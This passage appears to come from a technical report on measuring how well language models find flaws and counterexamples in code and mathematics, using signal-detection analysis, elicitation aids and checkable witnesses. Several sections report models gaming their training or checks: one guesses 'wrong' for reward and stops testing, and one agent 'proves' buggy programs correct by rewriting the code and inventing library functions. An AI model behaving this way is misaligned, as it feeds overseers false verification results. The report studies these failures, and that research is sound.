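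Suppose a model chooses correctly 75% of the time. Since z(75%) is 0.67, its d′ is about 0.95. Now suppose the same model takes an ordinary yes-or-no test with a very strict criterion, c = 2.5. Its recall will be about 2% and its false-alarm rate about 0.15%. On 100 flawed and 100 sound programs, it would typically flag two of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones, and an evaluator could easily conclude that it had no ability at all. With 100 pairs, the forced choice would put its d′ between roughly 0.6 and 1.3. (The two orders of a pair count as one pair here, because the answers are not independent.)

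The formula assumes that the evidence from flawed and sound items has equal spread, follows a normal distribution and is independent between the two programs. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. Independence is also doubtful for repaired twins, which share nearly all their code. If a strange variable name makes both versions look suspicious, the effect cancels out when the model compares them, so the choice is easier than it would be between two unrelated programs. If the evidence from the two versions has a correlation of 0.5, a score of 75% corresponds to a d′ of 0.67 instead of the 0.95 the formula gives.

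A forced choice and separate scores may give different values of d′. Cacioli tried both on the same models, with four possible answers to each factual question. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the forced choice gave a d′ of 3.3 and the scores gave 1.4 on a comparable measure. Part of the gap may come from the forced choice being too easy. The model got 97.5% right, and near 100% a small difference in accuracy makes a large difference to d′. The proportion of correct choices is safer to report, with d′ as a rough conversion.

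### Separate verdicts on paired code

Pairs of this kind already exist for security flaws. PrimeVul is a collection of functions in C and C++ from real projects, and part of it consists of vulnerable functions matched with the versions that programmers later patched. Researchers commonly show a model one version at a time and then score the two verdicts together. A pair has four possible outcomes, and uniform answers are easy to recognise among them:

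| Outcome | Always "safe" | Always "vulnerable" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Both "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Both "safe" | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used 187 PrimeVul pairs to study how models react to notes from a code-analysis tool, and also tested some models without notes. Without notes, a DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode off caught 45% of the vulnerable versions and, as the overall figures imply, wrongly flagged about 27% of the patched ones. With reasoning on, it caught 78% but cleared only 36% of the patched versions.

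Recall rose by 33 points with reasoning because c moved from about 0.4 to −0.5. Discrimination did not improve, as d′ was about 0.5 without reasoning and between 0.4 and 0.5 with it. Liu and Gao conclude that the models "differ mainly in their bias, not in their discrimination". Changing the criterion would reveal less here than on bAbI, because a d′ of 0.5 corresponds to choosing the vulnerable version only about 64% of the time in a forced choice.

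Scoring verdicts in pairs exposes a model's bias toward one answer but does not remove it. A model that is excellent at telling flawed code from sound will still get no pairs right if its threshold for saying "vulnerable" is so high that it calls both versions safe. In a preliminary experiment with 30 pairs, Liu and Gao's model judged both versions correctly in 10, compared with an average of 7.5 for coin flips. When they gave it the tool's findings as a checklist to work through, the number fell to five or six because the model judged more functions safe. To keep the model's readiness to say "vulnerable" from affecting the score, a test has to show it both versions together and make it choose the vulnerable one.

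### Small models and the demands of a test

The idea that a test can hide an ability comes partly from child psychology. A young child may have the skill a task is supposed to measure but fail for lack of memory or because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones.

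Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and measured each skill in a more demanding and a less demanding way. One puzzle says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the easier one, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. They made the same comparison for number patterns. For grammar, the demanding version was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the easier one was to check which sentence it gave a higher probability. They tested the prediction of a passage's last word in a similar way.

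The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. On those puzzles, the larger models tended strongly toward the tempting wrong answer, so the forced choice gave them no advantage. Within the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

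For reluctant verifiers, this suggests that a weak model's "none" is a particularly poor guide to whether it can tell flawed from sound. But Hu and Frank's study is old for this field, and none of its models were trained to follow instructions. Later work only partly fits the idea. Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger and instruction-trained models were usually less biased, and that smaller Gemma and Llama models gained most from correction. Neither result comes from repeating Hu and Frank's comparison on a flaw-finding task. Forced choices can also be harder than open questions if the wrong options are tempting enough. Hu and Frank cite West and colleagues, who used deliberately difficult options and found that models did better when they wrote their own answers.

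### A forced choice that found little

Removing the yes-or-no decision does not always reveal an ability to tell flawed from sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

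The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs (a d′ of about 0.36). Nearly all the other models were close to 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77% (a d′ of about 1.05). With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of around 10 points, so the ranking means little.

Showing Fable 5 the two proposals side by side hardly improved its agreement with the researchers. It still agreed with them 58% of the time when it scored each proposal alone and Baig and colleagues compared the scores. Changing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. A forced choice therefore needs to be run in both orders, because it can replace a model's bias towards "no" with a bias towards one position.

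Some of the errors came from a different bias. The researchers told the models not to dwell on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A forced choice corrects for a general reluctance to say "yes", but not for a model's tendency to judge by the wrong feature.

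A model that scores near chance may still be able to tell flawed work from sound. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model, which could not search the web. The labels are also experts' preferences, which are less certain evidence of a flaw than a program's demonstrable failure.

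### What a correct choice leaves open

A forced choice reveals that one of the two items is flawed. A verifier in actual use doesn't have this information, and deciding whether there is a flaw may be most of its job. A score of 75% on pairs shows that a model can use a difference between the versions when the test reveals that one of them is flawed.

A model may also use the difference between the two versions without understanding it. In one of Liu and Gao's examples, the patch adds a check that a number is not negative. A model that always prefers the version with more checks would choose correctly without working out what a negative number would do. To test for this, an evaluator can add a harmless but useless check to the vulnerable version, so that the number of checks no longer identifies the patched one. The same doubt applies to scores, because a model can produce a good ROC curve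 from superficial signs as well as from an understanding of the code.

Recognising the flawed item is also easier than producing a counterexample. Suppose a model sees two specifications for Java's Math.abs, one covering every 32-bit integer and the other leaving out the lowest. It might correctly pick the first as false because broader claims are more often false. It could do so without knowing what the function returns for the lowest integer, in which case it couldn't give a counterexample.

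## Would prompting, retries or training find the counterexample?

A model may recognise that a specification is false but be unable to name an input that breaks it. Evaluators can find out where it fails by giving it one kind of help at a time and recording when it starts to succeed.

### Removing one demand at a time

For the claim that Math.abs never returns a negative number, the tests could run as follows:

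- Ask for a counterexample or "none". Success shows that the model needs no help.
- Say that the claim is false and ask for the input that breaks it. If the model now answers −2,147,483,648, it could find the flaw all along, but under the plain question it stopped early or needed more evidence before reporting anything.
- Say where the flaw is, for example at the bottom of the number range. Success shows that the model understands this kind of flaw but did not look in the right place.
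- Offer a candidate, such as −2,147,483,648, and ask whether it breaks the claim. Success shows that the model can work out what the function returns and compare it with the claim.
- Let the model run code. Success shows that it can plan a search but makes mistakes when it has to trace the program in text.
- Allow more reasoning or more attempts. Success shows that the first search was too short or unlucky.
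- Train the model on other flaws. Success shows that a model of this size and design can do the task, though the original model may have been unable to.

Some of this help does part of the job for the model. Hu and Frank distinguish making a task easier from removing an unrelated demand. Smaller numbers make a sum easier, while replacing a word problem with a plain sum removes a demand unrelated to arithmetic. Naming the flaw's location or supplying a candidate is like making the numbers smaller. Nobody using a verifier on new code could give it that help, so success at those two steps shows which part of the task the model can do, but not that it could find flaws in practice.

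If a model finds the counterexample with help that a user could also give, it is able to find it. Failure is evidence of inability only to the extent that the help was thorough, since a model that finds nothing in ten seconds of running code might need a minute, or a hint to try extreme values first.

### Telling the model that a flaw exists

In the second test, the sentence "there is a flaw, find it" may make the model search harder, but it also lowers the criterion for reporting a flaw, much as calibration does. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 and a criterion (c) of 2. It flags 7% of flawed programs and 0.6% of sound ones. If the new sentence lowers c to zero and leaves d′ unchanged, the model flags 69% of flawed programs and 31% of sound ones. An evaluator who tested only flawed programs would see recall rise tenfold and might report a hidden ability to search.

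To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can give the same prompt with sound programs, where the sentence is untrue, and count the flaws the model invents. Or the evaluator can check each counterexample, since an invented one will fail.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can call faulty programs wrong far more often than it can find a working counterexample. The researchers asked models whether programs written for programming contests were correct. When a model judged a program wrong, it also had to write a short script that printed a failing input. Of 1,525 faulty programs from an online contest site, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, called about 87% wrong but produced a failing input for only about 13%.

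A second set contained one correct program for every two wrong ones, so always answering "wrong" would have scored 67%. The same model's verdicts on this set were right 66% of the time on the easier problems and 65% on the harder ones.

### A model that can check but cannot find

These invented results are for one model on 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones. In the third row, the evaluator names a suspicious line in the sound programs too.

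| Help given | Flawed programs: valid counterexamples | Sound programs: counterexamples claimed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| "There is a flaw, find it" | 4 | 85 |
| The line to look at | 7 | 80 |
| Tools to run the program | 6 | 3 |
| Tools and 50 attempts | 9 | 5 |

The evaluator also gives the model 200 candidate inputs for the flawed programs, half of which break them. The model accepts 94 of the 100 real counterexamples and 6 of the 100 false ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.1.

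A strict criterion can't be the main cause of the low recall. Once the evaluator said that a flaw existed, the model claimed counterexamples for most of the sound programs but produced only two more valid ones for the flawed programs. The results for the candidates show that it can read the specification and work out what a program does with a given input, but it lacks a way of choosing the input. More attempts add little because the model keeps proposing similar inputs.

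An evaluator could test this explanation by having a simple script propose extreme values, such as the lowest integer, zero and an empty list, for the model to check. If the script and model together find counterexamples for 50 of the programs, the model is useful in a verification system even though it finds almost none by itself.

The false candidates should look just as strange as the real ones, or the model could score well by accepting whatever looks odd.

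### REFUTE and what followed

Sinha and colleagues tried several of these kinds of help in February 2025. For their test set, REFUTE, they collected wrong contest programs and removed those that random inputs could break and those with deliberate traps, which left 324. Every prompt said that the program was wrong, so reluctance to report a flaw cannot explain the results. For two of the five models, the table gives the share of programs each one broke.

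| Help given | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the plain request | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| Three worked examples | 2.7% | 8.9% |
| A correct solution to read | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Running code, with feedback | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Random search, compared with the model's own slow solution | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Random search, compared with the correct solution | 15.1% | not tested |

Sinha and colleagues estimated from contest ratings that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch, but it found counterexamples to fewer than one in ten of the wrong solutions. Seeing the correct solution helped it find counterexamples to only about two more programs.

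DeepSeek-V3's 15.1% is the only result above 10% for any model in any setup, and it shows that the form of the help matters. In a random search, the model writes one program that generates inputs and a second, slow but simple, that is meant to give correct answers. A computer then looks for an input on which the second program disagrees with the incorrect program being tested. The models often got the second program wrong, which caused 32% of all o3-mini's attempts to fail. When the search used the official solution instead, the models no longer had to write that program. DeepSeek-V3 gained one point from reading the correct solution and eleven from having the search compare outputs with it.

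A single low score also understated what o3-mini could do across methods. Its random searches broke another 6% of the programs, none of which it had broken in its other attempts, not counting attempts in which it saw the correct solution.

These results are now out of date. In Deng and colleagues' tests, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of 2,125 wrong programs in one attempt without tools, and the best model broke 81.5%. The programs are different from REFUTE's, but 1,046 of them had passed a contest site's standard tests until another user found an input that broke them, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of these. On similar programs in REFUTE, the two best models of early 2025 succeeded about 4% of the time. REFUTE's results came from only five models, so they did not show that language models in general cannot find subtle counterexamples.

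The setup still makes a large difference for a weaker model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke 16.1% of the programs without tools and 40.6% when it could run code. By the definitions used here, much of its failure without tools was an elicitation limit. On the 1,525 programs from the contest site, tools raised the share it broke from 13% to 35% but lowered the share it called wrong from 87% to 69%, so an evaluator who measured only the recall of its verdicts would have concluded that the tools did harm.

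Reasoning before answering also helps. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports a substantial gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same kind of task, which it attributes to the need to build an input that satisfies several connected constraints at once.

### What retries can add

If a model finds a flaw with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

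1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A model that finds almost no flaws in one attempt could therefore find most of them in fifty. This requires the attempts to differ, and a model set to always choose the most probable word will mostly repeat itself.

The formula gives the right total only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that, out of 100 flaws, the model has a 50% chance of finding each of four on any attempt and can never find the other 96. Its average success on one attempt is still 2%, but after fifty attempts it will have found four flaws, while the formula predicts 64. If some flaws are harder than others, the true total is always lower than the prediction, because extra attempts are wasted on flaws the model has already found or cannot find.

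Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide real figures for comparison in *Learning to Disprove*. They tested models on 1,058 mathematical statements taken from textbooks of counterexamples and translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model succeeded if it disproved the statement with a proof that Lean accepted. The predictions below apply the formula to each model's success rate on one attempt.

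| Model | One attempt | Four attempts (predicted) | Nine attempts (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19 | 65 (74) | 103 (159) |
| Li and colleagues' trained model | 222 | 274 (646) | 302 (931) |

GPT-4.1 mini solved fewer than 2% of the problems on its first attempt but more than five times as many within nine attempts, so its first score was a poor measure of what it could find. The trained model gained much less from retries, because it solved most of the problems within its ability on the first attempt and retries seldom helped with the rest. Some of the remaining problems may have been impossible, since Li and colleagues acknowledge inaccuracies in the benchmark.

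Retries also increase false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a sound program on 2% of attempts, and the evaluator counts any "yes" in fifty attempts, the evaluator will flag 64% of sound programs in the equal-difficulty case. Retries are therefore most useful when a computer can check each counterexample and discard the invalid ones.

### Three passes over 200 conjectures

When people retry, they usually show the model its earlier work or switch to a stronger model rather than repeat exactly the same attempt. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did both in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, using 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. Each model could offer a proof or a counterexample, or leave the conjecture unresolved for the next pass.

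| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Material | full paper | extracted context and first attempt | extracted context and both attempts |
| Web search | yes | no | no |
| Conjectures attempted | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Proposed counterexamples | 49 | 15 | 6 |
| Proposed proofs | 33 | 11 | 11 |

The first pass found 49 counterexamples and later passes found 21 more, so stopping after one pass would have missed 30% of the total. The share of attempted conjectures for which a pass found a counterexample fell from about 25% to 13% and then to 7%. This fall could reflect differences in difficulty, a growing proportion of true conjectures among those left, or both. Nobody knows which of the unresolved conjectures have counterexamples, so an unresolved conjecture is not necessarily a miss.

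The study cannot show what caused the later successes, because the model, the material, web search and the instructions all changed between passes. Under the first prompt, an unresolved verdict was acceptable and a flawed claim was far worse. The second prompt made a complete proof or counterexample the main objective and instructed the model to keep going if its first approach failed. That wording could make a model search harder, but it could also make it quicker to claim success.

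A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution reviewed it. These copies accepted between 80% and 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two passes and all of those from the third. A copy may miss the same errors as the original, and Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to verify the results. Many of the counterexamples from the first two passes seemed to exploit careless wording in the conjectures. One refuted a conjecture about graphs by using a graph with a single point, which the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude.

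Earlier attempts can help or mislead a later one. Of the eleven proofs in the third pass, seven built on the previous work and four took a new approach. In one third-pass response, the model reported that a central inequality in the second attempt was false. Evaluators who give a model earlier attempts should therefore also run some attempts without them, in case the model repeats a mistake from them.

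### When one word brings out the answer

Models sometimes fail to use an ability they demonstrably have. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and gave the answer 3. In the other, the "3" appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. A model that corrects the user but not its own reply is able to correct the mistake.

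Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in users' messages and 28.4% of the same mistakes in its own replies has a blind spot of 64.5%. That was also the average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models could already make most of these corrections but did not start them on their own.

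Tsui suggests that the training examples are the cause. The typical example in ordinary collections of model answers contains no expressions such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while typical examples in two collections written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170.

This is strong evidence of hidden ability, but mainly for planted mistakes, some of them trivial. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in a user's message, and may have been unable to detect the rest.

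For verifiers, the finding applies most directly when a model checks its own program or has already written "none". An evaluator can add "Wait" after that answer and see whether the model then finds a valid counterexample. The evaluator should also add it after "none" on sound programs, where it might lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Adding it repeatedly may not help, since repeated use eventually reduced accuracy in the vulnerability tests described earlier.

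### An instruction that made things worse

Instructions meant to help a model can also hide an ability. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, studied whether models notice when a question relies on information that its source doesn't contain. To help Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, notice this, Madiraju told it to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding.

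The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. On questions that contained a contradiction, where REJECT was right, correct labels fell from 30% to 5%. An evaluator who had tried only this instruction would have thought the model almost unable to recognise contradictions. The result shows that a more careful-sounding prompt can score lower than the plain one, perhaps because the extra labels are hard for a small model to handle. Madiraju tested only one prompt on one model, so the result is not an argument against such instructions in general.

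Trying many prompts and reporting the best creates the opposite error. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true recall of 2%, and an evaluator tries them all on 100 flawed programs. If the results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one prompt will catch five or more. The evaluator should run the best prompt again on new programs before crediting it with an improvement.

### Does training reveal an ability or teach one?

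When no prompt works, evaluators can try training. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 traces of bugs that occur on every possible input. The traces came from Soteria, a tool that follows a program's possible paths while treating its inputs as unknown symbols. Each trace records how the program's memory changes and the conditions under which an error occurs. Training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The researchers then tested the model on the C programs described earlier, with and without reasoning before the answer.

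| Setup | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 48.0% |
| Two traces as examples in the prompt | 41.1% |
| Trained on the C files without traces | 40.2% |
| Trained on the bug traces | 56.7% |
| Trained on the bug traces, with reasoning | 67.3% |

Reasoning alone lowered recall slightly and training on traces alone raised it by 7.3 points, while the two together raised it by 17.9. The 7.3-point gain may not reflect better detection, because the same training reduced accuracy on sound programs from 90.7% to 80.0%. This implies that d′ fell from about 1.3 to 1.0 and that the model's criterion became less strict. Part of the fall in d′ may come from unreadable answers, which these figures count as wrong. With reasoning, the gain does appear to reflect better detection, since d′ among readable answers rose from about 1.4 in the original model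 to 2.1 in the trained one.

Two facts suggest that Qwen3-8B already had much of the necessary knowledge and learned to apply it, although there are also good arguments against this. The training took ten minutes, which is very little time to teach a model how programs work. The improvement also extended to properties that Soteria does not specifically check, such as whether a program terminates and whether its parallel parts interfere with each other.

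The content of the training clearly mattered, however. Training on the same C files without the traces made the model worse, so it did not simply benefit from seeing more code. Putting two traces in the prompt did not bring out the ability either, though two examples are a weak test of what prompting can do. The researchers think training gave the model knowledge that it could express only by reasoning at length. In RELIC, training on final answers alone brought no significant gain, which also suggests that a model may need to see the steps.

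In Tsui's experiment, fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The training plausibly revealed an existing ability, because models had already corrected the same mistakes in users' messages. The trace study has no such comparison, but researchers could make one by showing the original Qwen3-8B the input that triggers each violation it missed. If it then recognised most of the violations, training had probably improved its search for such inputs. If it still called the programs safe, training had more likely taught it something about how C behaves.

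This report defines capability limits in terms of prompts, tools and budgets, so if a model finds the counterexample only after training, the original model's "none" reflected a capability limit, as far as those trials could show. The training result is evidence that the limit was easy to remove, which matters to anyone judging whether a little extra work could make the model dangerous or useful.

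### Training a model to find counterexamples

Training can focus specifically on finding counterexamples. Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Disprove*, made about 575,000 candidate practice problems by deleting one condition from theorems with known proofs. If a theorem needs conditions H₁ and H₂ to reach its conclusion C, dropping H₁ will often leave a false claim. A counterexample to that claim must satisfy H₂ and violate C. It must also violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would guarantee C.

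Researchers trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that they worked. Most of the reward was for a full proof, and a smaller part was for proving that the proposed counterexample violated the deleted condition. The partial reward gave the models a training signal even when they could not finish the problem, and raised success on one attempt from about 43% to 49% on a validation set. On the 1,058 textbook statements, the trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing model.

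Dividing the work between two models also showed where each still failed. The 8-billion-parameter proposing model often made mistakes in simple calculations, and the 7-billion-parameter proving model often did not use the counterexample it received. Improving only one model would not fix the other's failures.

A model trained only on false claims may learn to call true ones false as well, which Li and colleagues' benchmarks could not detect because they contain only statements to disprove. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, also deleted conditions from theorems, and first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct counterexamples. Its success rate on new false claims rose from 30% to 35%, which could be due to chance. They then gave it 347 true theorems and asked whether each was true or false. Before training, the model called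 2.6% of them false and often ran out of space before giving a verdict. After training, it called 70% false. When the prompt had the same style as the training examples, the trained model recognised none of the true theorems, compared with 27% before training.

The training data contained no true claims, so the model learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed. It no longer answered "NONE" to any false claim, a change that an evaluator trying to eliminate uniform "no" answers might have welcomed.

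Zouak and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They compared two rewards. The first gave points only when the model's example broke the conclusion, so a failed example and "NONE" both scored zero. The second gave partial credit for satisfying the claim's conditions and took points away for "NONE". Across four training runs, the two versions found counterexamples to 46% and 49% of false claims, a difference too small to matter. But with the training-style prompt, the first version recognised 66% of the true theorems and the second only 33%, because its scoring encouraged offering an example even when it was unlikely to work.

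Deng and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to judge contest programs. In an early run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 85% of the training programs were wrong, so it could get more reward by guessing that a program was wrong than by looking for evidence. The model's reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. It also almost stopped testing the programs, going from about five tool uses per attempt to fewer than one.

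In training the final version, 5% of the full reward was for correctly saying that a program was wrong, 75% was for an input that broke it, and the rest was for intermediate steps and the type of failure. The share of wrong programs that the model broke rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. On the set that included correct programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%, so the extra counterexamples did not come from calling everything wrong. A single attempt by the trained model broke more programs than eight attempts by the original model without tools.

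## What changes when a counterexample must be checkable?

When Deng and colleagues trained their model on faulty programs, they reserved most of the reward for an input that made the program fail, which a computer can confirm. Evaluators can score answers more strictly with a witness rule, under which a "yes" counts only if it comes with a counterexample, or witness, that a program or proof checker confirms.

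For the Math.abs specification, the answer "yes, it fails at −2,147,483,648" would count, but "yes, it has a flaw" and "yes, it fails at −5" would not.

If the checker is correct, guessing "yes" no longer improves a model's score. A sound program has no counterexample, so every model's false-alarm rate is zero. A model that says "yes" to everything without giving a counterexample has a recall of zero, just like one that always says "none". High recall is therefore strong evidence that a model can find flaws, but low recall becomes harder to interpret, because a model that has found a flaw may still fail to produce a valid counterexample.

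The same ambiguity appears in *AnyPoC* (2026), a system that writes tests to confirm reported bugs. For each report, it returns either a test that triggers the bug or a symbol meaning that the report is wrong or the system could not produce a valid test.

### Finding, reporting and expressing a flaw

Under the witness rule, recall is a product:

recall = (share of flaws found) × (share of found flaws reported) × (share of reported flaws with a valid witness)

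Suppose a model finds half of the flaws, reports 90% of those it finds, and writes a valid witness for 20% of those it reports:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

On 100 flawed programs, the model finds 50 flaws and reports 45, but gets credit for only the 9 it supports with a valid counterexample. Writing the counterexample is its weakest step. If it did that perfectly, its recall would rise from 9% to 45%. Finding every flaw would raise recall only to 18%, and reporting every flaw it found would raise it only to 10%. An evaluator who responded to the 9% recall by giving the model more time to search would not be addressing its weakest step.

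Writing a valid witness can take skill. *WitnessGym* (2026) tests coding agents on building executable witnesses for bugs planted in real projects. An executable witness combines a concrete input with a harness, which is code that runs the relevant part of the program in the right environment and makes the failure visible. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the best and worst average performance differed by 50 percentage points.

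Even mature verification tools lose some credit when their counterexamples must be checked. In SV-COMP, a tool that reports a violation must supply a witness, and separate programs called validators try to confirm it, each with 90 seconds of processor time. If none succeeds, even a correct report earns nothing. Beyer and Strejček give results for the three top-ranked tools in the 2026 category that scores only reports of violations. UAutomizer had 4,864 confirmed reports and 569 that were correct but unconfirmed, so it lost credit for about 10% of its correct reports. CPAchecker lost credit for about 6% and Symbiotic for less than 1%. SMT-COMP, a contest for the logic solvers on which many verifiers rely, has a similar rule. A solver can report a small group of constraints that contradict each other, but it gets no point if no solver can verify the contradiction.

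The two verdicts can also require different evidence. For memory safety, SV-COMP requires a witness from a tool that reports a violation but not from one that declares the program safe, because the existing witness formats can't yet express proofs of memory safety. This makes "no flaw" the easier verdict to document in that category, although a tool still loses 32 points if that verdict is wrong.

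### Refuting Python programs with a proof

Lahiri's *Neuro-Formal Verification* shows how much worse language models can do when they have to put a flaw into checkable form. The test set has 103 pairs of Python programs, one correct and one buggy, that share a specification. The median program is seven lines long.

To refute a program, a model works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

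- It reads the documentation and writes down how the library functions behave and which inputs the program accepts. It does this before seeing the specification, so it cannot tailor these assumptions to the result.
- It translates the program into Dafny and labels every line as either a copy of a Python line or an addition. Automatic checks reject unlabelled code.
- It looks at the Python program and proposes an input that should break the specification.
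- It writes a proof that the program violates the specification on that input. It can revise the proof if Dafny rejects it, but it cannot change the translation.

One of Lahiri's examples is a function that should add one to every number in a list and then take the average. The buggy version adds one to the total instead. For a list of two zeros, the answer should be 1, but the buggy version returns 1/2, and Dafny confirms the violation. Failing to prove the function correct would not have been enough, because an unproved goal is, as Lahiri writes, "evidence about the proof search, not about the program".

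Lahiri allowed five full attempts per program and ten rounds of proof repair. The last column of the table counts the runs that never reached a proof because the Dafny code had type errors or failed the checks on the translation.

| Model | Buggy programs refuted | Correct programs wrongly refuted | Runs rejected before any proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 of 103 (46%) | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 of 101 (39%) | 2 | 159 |
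| GPT-5 mini | 34 of 103 (33%) | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 103 (7%) | 0 | 349 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reported a flaw in 7 of the 206 programs, all of them buggy. Its 349 rejected runs suggest that this number is low because its work often failed the checks, rather than because it almost always answers "no". Since there were only 206 programs, the 349 must include runs from a second set, in which the models tried to prove the programs correct. Across both sets, Haiku's work failed the checks in about 85% of 412 runs.

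If the rejections were spread evenly, Haiku reached the proof step on only about 16 of the 103 buggy programs and refuted 7 of those, or 44%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol refuted 47 of about 100. This comparison probably makes Haiku look better than it is, since the programs it translated may have been the easier ones. Still, much of the gap between the models' refutation rates across all the buggy programs, 7% and 46%, seems to come from their ability to write acceptable Dafny code, which is a different skill from noticing a bug in Python.

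### The same programs with a plain question

Lahiri also showed the model each program with its specification and asked only whether the program satisfied it. The model answered every time. It missed only 2 of the 103 buggy programs, but it rejected 56 of the 103 correct ones.

The table compares this with the Dafny procedure and the CBMC search described earlier. All three use GPT-5.6 Sol. CBMC explores a translated program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, and any outcome other than a violation counts as no verdict. The d′ and c values are calculated from the two rates.

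| Procedure | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98% | 54% | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Proof in Dafny | 46% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Search with CBMC | 63% | 7% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

An evaluator would conclude that the model misses almost no bugs if they used only the plain question, but more than half if they used only Dafny. The d′ values are much closer together than the recalls, so the procedures differ mainly in how readily they produce a "yes". But in the Dafny and CBMC rows, c doesn't measure the model's own reluctance to say "yes", because a failed translation or an unfinished proof also counts as a "no".

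A counterexample makes a wrong "yes" easier to investigate. Lahiri traced all six false refutations in the Dafny runs to inputs that break the specification as written. One function writes a number in binary between two "db" markers. Given −3, it returns "dbb11db", which violates the required format. The documentation never ruled out negative numbers, but the specification makes sense only without them, so Lahiri counted the refutation as an error. The model's 56 wrong rejections under the plain question came with no such inputs, so nobody can tell how many were due to similar gaps in the documentation.

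A proof checker also doesn't check whether the proof is about the right program. In another experiment, Lahiri let an agent write the Dafny program and its proof together, with no restrictions on the translation. The agent "proved" 98% of both the correct and the buggy programs correct, so its verdict was almost always "no flaw", backed by a machine-checked proof. In 57% of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code. In another 35%, it had restated the goal using library functions it had invented.

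### A witness in ordinary language

Some claims are too informal for a proof checker, but a model can still be required to give a concrete case. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. One rule is that the model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code meant for use should run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The model can't obey both rules, so this situation is a witness to the contradiction.

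In general, two rules are inconsistent if both apply in some possible situation and no response satisfies both, even after accounting for the exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. Rules with different levels of authority don't count, because the document already gives one priority over the other.

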